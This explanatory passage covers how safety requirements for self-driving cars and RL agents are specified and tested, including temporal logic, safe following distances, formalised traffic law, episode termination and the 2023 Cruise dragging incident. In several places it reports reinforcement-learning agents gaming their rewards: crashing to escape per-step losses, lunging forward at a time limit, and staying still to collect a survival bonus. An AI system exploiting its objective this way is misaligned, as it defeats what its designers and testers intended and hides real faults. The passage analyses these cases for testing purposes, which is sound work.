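"Must not" applies to every moment of a drive. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic ("not", "and", "or", "if … then") with operators for time. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left" as examples of driving requirements in this style. With G for "always" (short for "globally"), the collision requirement is

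G ¬collision

or "at every step, no collision". F stands for "eventually" (short for "finally").

The simplest version, linear temporal logic, can express the order of events but not how long something lasts, so *TR2MTL* (2024) rejects it for traffic rules. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so F[0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 seconds". Signal temporal logic also has time limits and works directly on measured quantities such as distance and speed.

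Signal temporal logic can also grade a drive by giving each requirement a *robustness value*. The value is positive if the drive satisfies the requirement and negative if the drive violates it, and its size shows by how much. For "the distance is above c", the value at one moment is the distance minus c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

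Suppose that a car's distance to the nearest obstacle at four successive steps is 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0 metres.

| Step | Distance (m) | Margin for "above 0" | Margin for "at least 0.5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Always (smallest) | | **0.4** | **−0.1** |

The car satisfies "always above 0" with 40 centimetres to spare and violates "always at least 0.5 m" by 10 centimetres. (A value of exactly zero doesn't settle the matter, because a distance of 0 fails "above 0" but satisfies "at least 0".)

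If the distances were rewards, their sum would be 6.6. Ten more steps at 3.0 metres would raise the sum to 36.6 but leave both robustness values unchanged, because "always" takes the minimum over time.

The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) counts this grading as an advantage of temporal logic. However, a car that gets as close as 0.4 metres to an obstacle once has the same robustness value as a car that stays at 0.4 metres for the whole drive. The value can also depend on the choice of units. For "keep 0.5 metres away and stay below 30 metres per second", the program has to pick the smaller of a number of metres and a number of metres per second. Sun and colleagues make their margins comparable by rescaling each to lie between 0 and 1 before combining them, but somebody still has to choose the scales.

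### The safe following distance

A car that follows a lorry at 5 metres on a motorway may go an hour without touching anything. The collision predicate stays false throughout, although the car would hit the lorry if the lorry braked hard. A tester who wants to catch this needs a requirement on the gap between the two vehicles.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a requirement as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for when a self-driving car has taken reasonable care. They start from a worst case in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the cars still don't collide. The smallest safe gap is

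d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d_min: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the response time of the rear car
- a: the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- b_min: the least braking that the rear car applies after responding
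- b_max: the hardest braking expected of the front car

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at its minimum of 4 m/s². The front car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8, or about 120.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56.3 metres, so the rear car travels about 79 metres farther in total.

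A tester who adopts this distance as a requirement will count a gap of 60 metres as a violation, even if the cars never touch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead call a gap below d_min "dangerous" and specify a proper response to it. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a. It must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must not set off while the gap is dangerous. They prove that a rear car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the model formally, including for cars that drive towards each other.

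If another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead and leaves a gap smaller than d_min, the car violates a requirement to keep d_min, but it still meets the requirement to respond properly if it brakes as prescribed.

Both depend heavily on the assumed numbers. The safe gap is 79 metres if the rear car brakes half as hard as the front car, but only 19 metres if both brake at 8 m/s². If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary, which would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values.

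### Traffic law as formulas

Road law already has rules about distance, but it states them in words that leave room for judgment. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated a set of rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic. They collected the rules from statutes, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and restated each one in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. Then they defined the predicates and wrote the formulas. Their rule on distance is, in simplified form,

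G (same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ no cut-in during the last 3 seconds → safe distance)

The part before the arrow describes when the rule applies, and the part after it describes what the car must do. The exception for cut-ins gives the car three seconds to restore the gap.

Their formula for the safe distance is nearly the same as the one above, but it leaves out the acceleration during the response time. They assume a response time of 0.3 s, and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. At 30 m/s, the required gap is then about 11 metres instead of 79, so a car following at 40 metres satisfies this version but violates the one above.

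When they tested more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most from a drone survey of German motorways, only 62.92% kept this lenient distance. The speed limits were obeyed by 77.92%, and every rule tested by 36.56%. Based on the rates for each rule, 34.7% would have obeyed them all if no vehicle had broken more than one. The actual figure is close to this, so the vehicles that followed too closely were mostly not the ones that drove too fast.

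The rules on stopping, on U-turns and reversing, and on forming an emergency lane in a traffic jam all had 100% compliance, but only because the situations they cover never occurred in the recordings. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a car that never meets a traffic jam obeys every rule about what to do in one.

The later study of intersections has the same problem with stop signs. Its rule requires a vehicle to stand within a metre of the stop line for three seconds before crossing, where standing means moving at 0.1 m/s or less. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the share among those that did must have been much lower. The violators mostly rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just after it. The researchers chose the three seconds and the one metre themselves, and whether a count of such violations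 is alarming depends on those choices. Readers need these thresholds and the number of vehicles to which the rule applied to interpret a compliance rate.

### When requirements conflict

Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. The car can't meet both the requirement to avoid obstacles and the requirement not to cross the line. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who developed self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, handle such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) with a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority.

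Each rule is a function that assigns a number to a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone on the road. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule of higher priority. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses the line. In another example, collisions for which the car would be at fault rank above collisions caused by others.

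The order can also be incomplete. If nobody has decided whether staying in lane matters more than keeping clear of obstacles, the rulebook leaves some outcomes unranked, and the developers may choose between them. A rulebook with a complete order is the strict priority discussed earlier, but it ranks only definite outcomes. A planner on a real road has to choose between uncertain outcomes, and the definition doesn't cover how to weigh a small risk of violating an important rule against a certain violation of a minor one.

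The car that crosses the double line still has a number above zero for that rule, even though avoiding the collision has priority, so a tester who has the rule on the list will record a faulty state. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) instead adds exceptions to the "if" part of a rule. If the line rule included "unless the car has to avoid a collision", crossing the line for that reason would not be a violation. A rulebook therefore produces more recorded violations than a list with exceptions for the same driving.

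Censi and colleagues want measures of violation that are useful when a violation can't be avoided. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least slow down. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they suggest the time spent above it, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. These measures can rank violations differently from the robustness value. If one car exceeds the limit by 1 km/h for 60 seconds and another by 20 km/h for 2 seconds, the first is worse by time (60 against 2) and by the product (60 against 40), while the second is worse by robustness (−20 against −1). Both cars violate the limit by all three measures, and the definition of a faulty state depends only on whether there was a violation.

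### Translating rules with language models

Writing such formulas by hand takes experts a long time, and traffic laws differ between countries and change. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to translate the laws into formulas. An early system, TR2MTL, reached 72.91% accuracy with GPT-4, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

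In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules about the solid white line into the logic programming language Prolog. They had drawn the rules from German court decisions. One rule forbids drivers to use the oncoming lane for overtaking on a road with such a line. A correct translation must not forbid overtaking altogether, and it must include facts that the rule leaves out, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. The researchers had the model identify who does what under which conditions, describe the scene in words, and then write the code. It translated 75% of the rules correctly this way, compared with 60% when it worked directly from the original wording with nineteen examples, and 55% when it started from a simplified, more regular English.

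The gap between 75% and 60% is three of the twenty rules, all of them about one road marking, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026. The result is decent evidence that the staged prompt helped this model on these rules, but weak evidence of how accurately current models could translate a whole traffic code.

A correct formula also has to be applied to the right situations. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to match each one to the situations it covers, chosen from 227 categories. With a plain prompt, the model found 95.6% of the correct categories, but only 19.3% of the categories it chose were correct. It tended to assign any provision that mentions traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks, even if the text mentions neither. A checker built on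 these matches would report many violations of rules that didn't apply. The researchers' method, which trains a small added prompt for each category, still found 95.3% of the correct categories and raised the share of correct choices to 76.3%, which leaves almost a quarter wrong. They also scored the driving requirements derived from the provisions by how closely the wording matched a reference text, a score that can be high even if a "not" is missing.

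*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models translate requirements of the form "if this happens, do that" well, but do much worse on permissions, exclusions and distinctions between roles, even in short sentences. All three are common in traffic law. *LTLGuard* (2026) and *ReasonSTL* (2026) both score a formula's form separately from its meaning, because a well-formed formula can still state the wrong requirement.

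Some requirements leave out information that a formula needs, such as a threshold or a time limit. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) presents a benchmark of 3,556 requirements for driver assistance, drones and other machines, and 43 of the 500 cases in its main evaluation are incomplete in this way. A translator can't tell from "Keep a safe distance", for example, whether it means 11 metres or 79, so a person has to decide.

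### The parked car

A car that never leaves its parking place satisfies G ¬collision unless something hits it. It also meets the other requirements so far, because it keeps its distance, runs no red lights and crosses no solid lines.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car surrounded by other cars can't guarantee that it won't be hit, and that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They therefore want their rules to allow agile as well as safe driving. But the rules only limit what a car may do, so a car that stays parked still satisfies them.

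The problem also occurs in traffic, where a check for collisions would pass a car that stops in the wrong place. Jian and colleagues cite reports of a Waymo robotaxi that stopped illegally and got in the way of emergency crews, and of a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues.

Some traffic rules cover such cases. The motorway rules by Maierhofer and colleagues forbid stopping unless there is congestion or a stationary vehicle directly ahead. They also forbid driving 15 m/s or more below the permitted or suggested speed without a slow vehicle in front. A car that parks on the motorway violates both rules, but a car that never enters the motorway violates neither.

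To catch that car, the tester needs a separate progress requirement, such as

F[0,1800] at destination

which means that the car arrives within 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. The time limit is essential. Without it, a car that is still parked after a week might yet arrive, and no test of finite length could show a violation. The requirement also needs exceptions or a low priority, since a car shouldn't speed through fog to meet a deadline. In one of the rulebooks by Censi and colleagues, the rule against getting stuck behind an obstacle ranks above staying in lane and above keeping a wide clearance. The car then squeezes past or leaves its lane rather than waiting for ever.

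Driving benchmarks usually measure both collisions and progress along the route, but they combine the two in different ways. A tester with a list of requirements doesn't need to combine them. The parked car has no collisions and one missed deadline, while a car that speeds and crashes just short of its destination has one collision and one missed deadline. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat late arrival as a matter of reward, but if the list includes a deadline, missing it puts the car in a faulty state, just as a collision does.

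## Why is a faulty state usually an end state, and when should it not be?

A simulated drive usually ends at a collision because a developer set the simulator to stop there. The definition of a faulty state doesn't require the run to end. A run can also end without a functional fault, as when the pole falls in Cart-Pole, or continue after a fault, as when a car ignores a stop sign and drives on to ignore the next one.

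Developers have good reasons to stop at a violation, though each reason covers less than it first seems to.

### A verdict that later driving can't change

"Must not hit obstacles" is a *safety property*, the computer science term for a requirement that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this idea by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying the property. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment and can't be undone later in the run.

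*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls an opening stretch that already violates a requirement a *bad prefix*. For the requirement G ¬collision, any opening stretch that contains a collision is a bad prefix. If a car hits a bollard in the ninth second and then drives perfectly for an hour, it has still violated the requirement. A program that only checks whether the car meets this requirement can therefore stop at the ninth second.

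Alpern and Schneider call a requirement without a deadline, such as "the car eventually arrives", a *liveness property*, because the car may still arrive however long it has been driving. With the half-hour deadline from the previous section, a late drive is a bad prefix, even if the car is undamaged and a minute from its goal. A requirement can therefore be permanently violated while the car is still able to drive.

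A violation also settles the result for only one requirement at a time. After hitting the bollard, the car could still run a red light or hit a pedestrian while reversing away, so a tester with several requirements to check can learn from the rest of the drive.

### When the simulator has nothing more to compute

Some simulators can't model what happens after a violation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library of practice problems for reinforcement learning, and notes that its classic control problems, which include Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, leave out collision detection and contact forces. If a Cart-Pole run continued past the end of the track, the equations would move the cart as if the track went on forever. The recorded states would be wrong, so it makes sense to end the run.

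Driving simulators usually model contact, but they are less likely to model a bent wheel, a sensor knocked out of alignment or a person lying under the car. Even without a crash, the simulator in the J-turn trials calculated sideways forces that no tyre could produce. Developers who keep a simulation running after an impact have to check which of the later states they can trust.

### What an agent learns from an ending

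The end of an episode also affects learning. Many algorithms estimate the *value* of each state, which is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. Suppose an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′. The algorithm then moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target y. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target as

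y = r, if the environment ended the episode

y = r + g × v(s′), otherwise

where g is the discount factor and v(s′) is the current estimate for the new state. Researchers call this use of one estimate to update another *bootstrapping*. When an episode ends, the algorithm sets all future reward to zero.

For example, take a car that earns 1 point per step, with g = 0.99 and an estimated value of 60 for the next state. If the car drives on, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. If it crashes and the episode ends, the target is 1. The crash lowers the target by 59.4 points, even though the reward function has no term for collisions.

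That loss equals the reward the car would otherwise have expected, so it is small when there is little left to gain. Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars problem shows this. A car is in a queue, nine slots from its exit, and earns one point if it gets there. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving forward one slot, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of a collision. A collision ends the episode and carries no penalty.

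With unlimited time, a car that always stays in the queue is sure to reach the exit, while one that always overtakes reaches it only about 35% of the time and crashes otherwise. But with only nine steps left to cover the nine slots, the car reaches the exit 0.2% of the time by staying in the queue and 13% of the time by overtaking. Overtaking then causes a collision 61% of the time, but the car loses almost nothing by crashing because it would probably have missed the exit anyway. When Pardo and colleagues gave the agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to adapt its choices to the time and distance left.

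Ending the episode therefore does little to deter a car that is about to miss its deadline, which is when it has the most to gain from a risky manoeuvre.

### Time limits are a different kind of ending

Most simulated drives also have a time limit, and running out of time shouldn't affect learning the way a crash does. Gymnasium therefore reports two flags. *Terminated* means the agent reached a state that ends the task, such as success or failure. *Truncated* means something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the episode short.

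Older versions of the library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, combined both in one signal, "done". According to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, developers often used "done" to decide whether to bootstrap. In the highway example, this gives a car on a clear road at the ten-second limit the same target as a car that has just hit a lorry. The correct target is

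y = r + g × (1 − terminated) × v(s′)

where "terminated" is 1 if the episode terminated and 0 if it didn't.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the correction significantly improved results for simulated walking robots, especially those that often reached the time limit. Pardo and colleagues applied it to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

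They also trained Hopper to get as far as possible within a fixed time, and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Towers and colleagues describe a similar case with a racing car. If the race terminates after the last lap, a car that is about to crash just past the finishing line loses no reward for it.

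A tester who checks states only until the episode ends will miss both of these faults. Test runs should therefore last longer than the training episodes, at least where the real machine will have to keep running.

#### Choosing the wrong flag

An environment can also record a violation under the wrong flag. The Farama Foundation's guide lists a robot falling over as an example of termination, but a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. Truncation is reasonable if the boundary is only a convenience for the simulation. If staying in bounds is a requirement, as it is for the cart on its track, truncation removes the deterrent, because the algorithm adds the estimated value of the state beyond the boundary as though the agent could continue from there.

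Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced more than 20 types of mistake, including mistakes of this kind. In some Hopper runs, they reported a fall as a time limit or left it out. In other runs, they corrupted observations, actions or rewards. Almost none of the mistakes raised an error. Checking whether the agent's reward had improved enough during training caught no more than one run in ten when the mistake affected at most a tenth of the values. A separate record of the number, length and reward of the episodes didn't reveal endings with the wrong flag, because a wrong flag changes none of these. Gou and Lu caught them by comparing, step by step, what the simulator sent with what the training program received.

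Most of the trained policies still performed well. Of the 728 runs with mistakes that passed both checks on the learning curve, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below runs without mistakes. These figures pool all types of mistake and come from four simulated tasks with frequent rewards. They are good evidence that a developer can overlook a wrong flag, but they don't show how much a wrong flag harms a driving policy.

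### When crashing pays

Setting future reward to zero deters a crash only if that reward would have been positive. Suppose a car loses 1 point per step, has 100 steps left and would lose 50 points for a collision. It loses 100 points if it drives on but only 50 if it crashes at once, so an agent that maximises its reward should crash.

Without discounting, crashing gives a higher return than driving on whenever more than 50 steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 100 steps reduce the return by about 63 points, and crashing gives the higher return if at least 69 steps remain. The slow collision in the table of four drives, with −30 instead of −100, is an extreme case because that reward has no collision penalty.

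Mountain Car also deducts a point per step, so an agent could score better by ending the run early with a fault. Giving the lowest possible reward for crossing the left-hand border prevents this. The agent that Zolfagharian and colleagues trained scored −125 on average. If crossing the border only ended the run, a car that crossed it after 40 steps would score −40, well above that average.

A developer can raise the collision penalty until it exceeds everything the car could lose by driving on, or add a constant to every step reward to make them all positive. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best in a task of fixed length, but it can if the agent is able to end the episode early, because every extra step now brings a bonus.

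In the highway example, a bonus of 1.5 points per step raises the slow, safe drive to +50 and the slow drive with a collision to +15. The slow car therefore no longer gains by crashing to escape further losses. But the fast car that crashes after 9.5 seconds now scores 237.5, far more than the slow, safe drive, so speed can still make up for a collision.

A survival bonus can also lead an agent to stay still, like a parked car. Some of the agents that Pardo and colleagues trained without discounting or information about the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

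### Ending the reward without ending the run

So far, a violation has either ended the episode or had no effect on it. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) instead reduce the future reward after a violation but keep the simulation running. They used this method, Constraints as Terminations, to train Solo-12, a four-legged robot, to walk and climb.

At each step, the method calculates a termination probability δ. For each constraint, such as a limit on the torque in a joint, it computes

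p_max × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

and δ is the largest of these numbers. The fraction can't exceed 1, and the "largest recent violation" is a running average that the method updates during training. If the robot keeps every constraint, δ is zero. Otherwise, the method multiplies all rewards from that step onwards by 1 − δ.

Suppose p_max is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half as much as the largest recent violation. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. After five such steps in a row, it keeps about 51%. The robot can still earn reward, so it can learn to bring the torque back under the limit.

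Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for constraints the robot should never violate, such as keeping its knees and body off the ground. For most other constraints, they raised p_max from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot could make mistakes early on.

This gradual approach was necessary because the robot learned nothing and earned no reward when they ended all future reward at any violation. The same happened when they set p_max to 1 for every constraint. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates at least one of the more than 60 constraints, so it never receives any reward to learn from.

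With the graded version, the simulated robot averaged a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a competing method for learning under constraints, it averaged 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The comparison covers one robot and four training runs per method, and Chane-Sane and colleagues had to reproduce the competing method. But they also tested their policies on the real robot, which completed 79.4% of its attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform, and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

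*SoloParkour* (2024), a later project with the same type of robot, adopted the method with the same division between strict and gradual constraints. It also added a survival bonus of 0.5 points per step and replaced any negative total with zero. The method needs non-negative rewards because multiplying a future loss by 0.875 shrinks it, so a robot that expected only losses would gain by violating a constraint.

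This approach lets the developer of a driving policy decide separately whether a violation ends the episode for learning and whether it stops the simulation. A violation can count as a partial or complete end for learning while the simulator keeps running and the tester keeps counting faults. But the deterrent is still the loss of a share of future reward, so, like any other ending, it is weak when the car has little reward left to gain.

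### Violations that nobody counts

If every run ends at its first violation, a tester can't tell a policy that fails once from one that fails constantly. Suppose a route has ten stop signs. One policy ignores all of them, and another ignores each with a probability of 10%. If runs continue to the end of the route, the first policy averages ten violations per run and the second averages one. If runs end at the first violation, the averages are 1 and 0.65, so the first policy looks only about one and a half times worse instead of ten times worse.

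The tester can correct for this by dividing the number of violations by the number of stop signs the car reached, rather than by the number of runs. This gives one violation per sign for the first policy and 0.1 for the second. The correction doesn't help with places the car seldom reaches. The second policy gets to the tenth sign in only 39% of its runs, and the first never gets past the first sign. If the last junction on the route is unusually difficult, most of the testing happens at the earlier ones.

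Ending a run at a harmless state can also hide a violation that would have happened later. When a falling pole ends a Cart-Pole run, the cart may have been rolling towards the edge of the track, but the simulator stopped before it got there. A policy that drops the pole early can therefore have fewer functional faults than one that balances it well but sometimes drifts too far.

The software can also leave the faulty state out of the observations it returns. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library, keeps the two flags but restarts each environment automatically when an episode ends. If a collision ends the episode, the library returns an observation from the next episode and stores the last observation of the crashed run separately. A program that checks only the returned observations would miss every collision that ends a run.

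### After the impact: San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's November recall report to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the driverless car braked hard, hit the woman and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her forward about 20 feet (6 metres).

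Cruise also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the car reached 7.7 miles per hour during the pullover. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was in a similar situation.

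A test that ends at the first contact would have recorded one collision, which followed from another driver's mistake, and stopped before the dragging began. It would have missed the pullover, which was the Cruise car's own action and the part of the event the company had the most control over.

To catch the pullover, a tester needs a requirement for what happens after an impact. For example, after contact with a person, the car must stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath it or caught on it. Like the rule on traffic jams, this requirement is met automatically in any run where the situation never arises. If every run ends at the moment of contact, the car has no chance to violate the requirement, so a developer could run a million tests without finding a violation of it or learning how the car behaves after hitting someone.

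The requirement has to distinguish between types of contact, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after scraping a mirror may cause another crash. Pulling over is often right in that case. The Cruise car responded wrongly because its software misclassified the collision. A simulator records the pedestrian's true position, so a tester can check the requirement against it and count the violation regardless of how the car's software classified the collision.

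The case shows that a car can do serious harm after a collision, and that staying still and pulling over can each be the wrong response. It isn't evidence about what reinforcement learning produces, because engineers may well have programmed the pullover by hand.

If every training episode ends at the first contact, a learned policy is also never trained in what to do next. If the car hits someone on a real road, the network will still choose an action, but training will not have shaped that choice. To train and test this behaviour, developers can start some episodes just after an impact, with a person beside or beneath the car, and let the simulation continue.

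## Is every collision the policy's fault?

In the San Francisco accident, the Cruise car violated the requirement "must not hit anyone" at the first contact, although another driver's mistake had led to the collision. A tester who wants to hold the policy responsible must also determine whether any policy could have avoided the collision and whether this one caused it.

No, a collision counts as a faulty state even when the policy didn't cause it. A car waiting at a red light is in a faulty state once another car hits it from behind, though no policy could have done much to prevent that. Even an avoidable collision can have a cause other than the policy. For example, the policy may correctly choose to brake, but a misfiring command makes the car accelerate, as in the faults that Natan and colleagues study.

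### States from which every action leads to a collision

Roboticists call a state an *inevitable collision state* if the robot will eventually collide whatever it does. Fraichard and Asama define these states in *Inevitable collision states*, taking into account how both the robot and the obstacles move. *The region of inevitable collision*, in LaValle's planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. The vehicle hasn't touched anything, so it isn't yet in a faulty state, but it can no longer stop or turn in time.

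Suppose that a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

If an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², braking alone can't prevent a collision. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 15), or about 12.6 m/s. If it takes half a second to respond, it hits at about 17.9 m/s.

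The car might still swerve. Without braking, it reaches the obstacle in 0.75 seconds, and a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² moves it at most 2.25 metres in that time, even if the wheels turn instantly. That may be enough to miss a pedestrian if the next lane is free, but not a lorry standing across the road. So whether a collision is inevitable depends on the surroundings as well as the speed and distance.

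The mistake can come well before the collision. Suppose the obstacle is a lorry that blocks the road and is visible from 100 metres away, and the policy chooses an action ten times per second. At 26 metres the car can still stop. If the policy keeps the car at the same speed for one more step, the car is at 24 metres, and full braking ends in an impact at 4 m/s two seconds later. A developer who looks only at the last actions before the impact will see full braking and miss the earlier mistake.

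Anyone who calls a collision unavoidable has to state from which moment. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car that is going too fast to stop, the collision is unavoidable from then on, and the policy may have made no mistake after the pedestrian appeared. But the collision was still avoidable ten seconds earlier, when the policy chose its speed for a street lined with vans, because a car travelling at 15 m/s could have stopped in about 14 metres.

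Some collisions are entirely someone else's fault. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety* (2022) describes another road user who abruptly swerves into a vehicle's path, after which every possible trajectory ends in a collision. A car could rule this out only by keeping away from everyone who might swerve. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out that a robot doing this in a crowd would have to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot accept some risk.

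Testers can work out by hand whether a collision was avoidable in the braking example, but not at a busy junction. According to *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020), computing the full set of inevitable collision states (those from which no action can prevent a collision) is infeasible without simplifying assumptions, which can lead to overcautious plans around other road users.

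### Bugs as avoidable failures

Researchers who test policies for AI planning build avoidability into their definition of a bug. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, object that earlier testing work implicitly assumed that a correctly designed system can always avoid failure. They compare P(π, s), the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s, with P\*(s), the lowest probability of failure that any policy achieves from there. The state s is a bug in π if

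P(π, s) > P\*(s)

A run fails, and so has a functional fault, if it reaches a state that meets a failure condition, such as a collision. The policy has a bug in a state only if another policy would fail less often from there. For example, if even the best policy collides in 30% of runs from some state, a policy that also collides in 30% has no bug there. But a policy that collides in only 1% of runs has a bug if another policy never collides from the same state.

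A tester would need the best possible policy to calculate P\*(s). *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) notes that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning. Testers therefore use methods that show that some failures were avoidable and leave the rest undecided.

The question is easier to answer if chance is held fixed. A simulator draws its random events from a sequence that depends on a starting number, the seed, so a tester can replay a drive with the same random events. Eniser and colleagues call a failed run a *seed-bug* if some policy succeeds with the same seed. This definition relies on hindsight. If a tyre bursts on a car in the left lane and a policy in the right lane would have avoided the crash, the crash counts as a seed-bug even if the left lane is safer on average. Eniser and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but seed-bugs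 are much faster to check, and in their experiments most states with seed-bugs were also bugs under the stricter definition.

### Comparing with a second policy

The most direct way to show that a failure was avoidable is to find a policy that avoids it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) does this in a comparison of *fuzzers*, programs that generate many test situations to search for failures. A fuzzer can produce a situation that no policy could handle, and counting the resulting failure as a fault would make the tested agent look worse than it is.

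*MDPFuzz* (2021), one of these fuzzers, alters starting states only within a range meant to keep them solvable. But a test in the CARLA driving simulator consists of 66 numbers that set, among other things, the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Kang and colleagues consider it impractical to check every configuration directly. They count a failed test only if an independently trained *validation policy* completes the task from the same configuration.

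| Test problem | Failure rate of the tested agent | Validation policy | Failure rate of the validation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1.1% | PPO | 0% |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 1.6% | SAC | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | CaRL | 2.5% |

These rates come from random tests. PPO and SAC are general learning algorithms, each used here to train one policy, while CaRL is itself a driving policy. In CARLA, a test also fails if the car doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps, so not every failed test is a collision.

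If the validation policy succeeds, the task was possible. If it fails too, the test is inconclusive, and Kang and colleagues leave it out. At the rates in the table, the tested agent would fail about 72 of 1,000 random CARLA tests, and CaRL about 25. The check would discard between none and about a third of the 72 failures, depending on how many tests both agents fail. Fuzzers look for difficult situations, where CaRL probably fails more often too.

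Some of the discarded tests may be impossible to pass. Others may reveal a weakness that both policies share, perhaps because they were trained in the same simulator and never encountered a certain kind of junction. The check discards these failures too, even though a better policy could have avoided them. The count is therefore conservative, as Kang and colleagues intend, and readers need the number of discarded failures to judge how much it leaves out.

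A success by the validation policy can also mislead. If it receives the exact position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van, its success doesn't show that a car with ordinary cameras could have reacted in time. If the traffic moves differently in the second run, the validation policy may have been luckier.

### Comparing a hard situation with an easier one

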